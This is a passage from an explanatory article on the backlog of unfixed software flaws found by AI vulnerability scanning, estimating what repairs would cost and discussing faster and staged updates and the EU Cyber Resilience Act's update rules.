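Access does little to help maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. In November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed, and maintainers were fixing about 90 a month. Clearing the backlog in 18 months would take about 250 fixes a month. If each fix needed ten days of skilled work, the whole backlog would take about 200 person-years, or $40 million at $200,000 per person per year. That is 4% of the value of the access OpenAI has promised to subsidise.

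The estimate suggests that a few large companies could pay for most of this work, although the ten days are a guess. Even with enough money, it takes time to find or train people who know a project's code. Someone also has to review every patch, since a careless one can add a new flaw. The money is probably best spent paying existing maintainers for more of their time and giving them experts who check reports and test fixes, as Patch the Planet does. Free scans, which OpenAI and Z.ai both offer, add to the queue unless someone also pays for the repairs.

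Installing updates faster would help with flaws from any source, because it shortens the time users are exposed after a fix becomes public. Projects can also shorten that time by keeping a fix out of their public code until the update is ready. For Firefox in early 2026, this would have removed a median of 19 days in which attackers could study a fix before users could install it.

Automatic updates carry their own risk, because a faulty one reaches everybody at once. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. Suppliers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small share of machines first and watching them for a few hours. This uses some of the time before attackers have an exploit, but much less than waiting for each customer to approve the update.

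Customers can install security updates only if manufacturers write them. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and to install them automatically by default where suitable. Products already on the market by then are largely exempt unless they change substantially, so owners of old pump controllers and medical scanners will have to disconnect them from the internet or pay to replace them.
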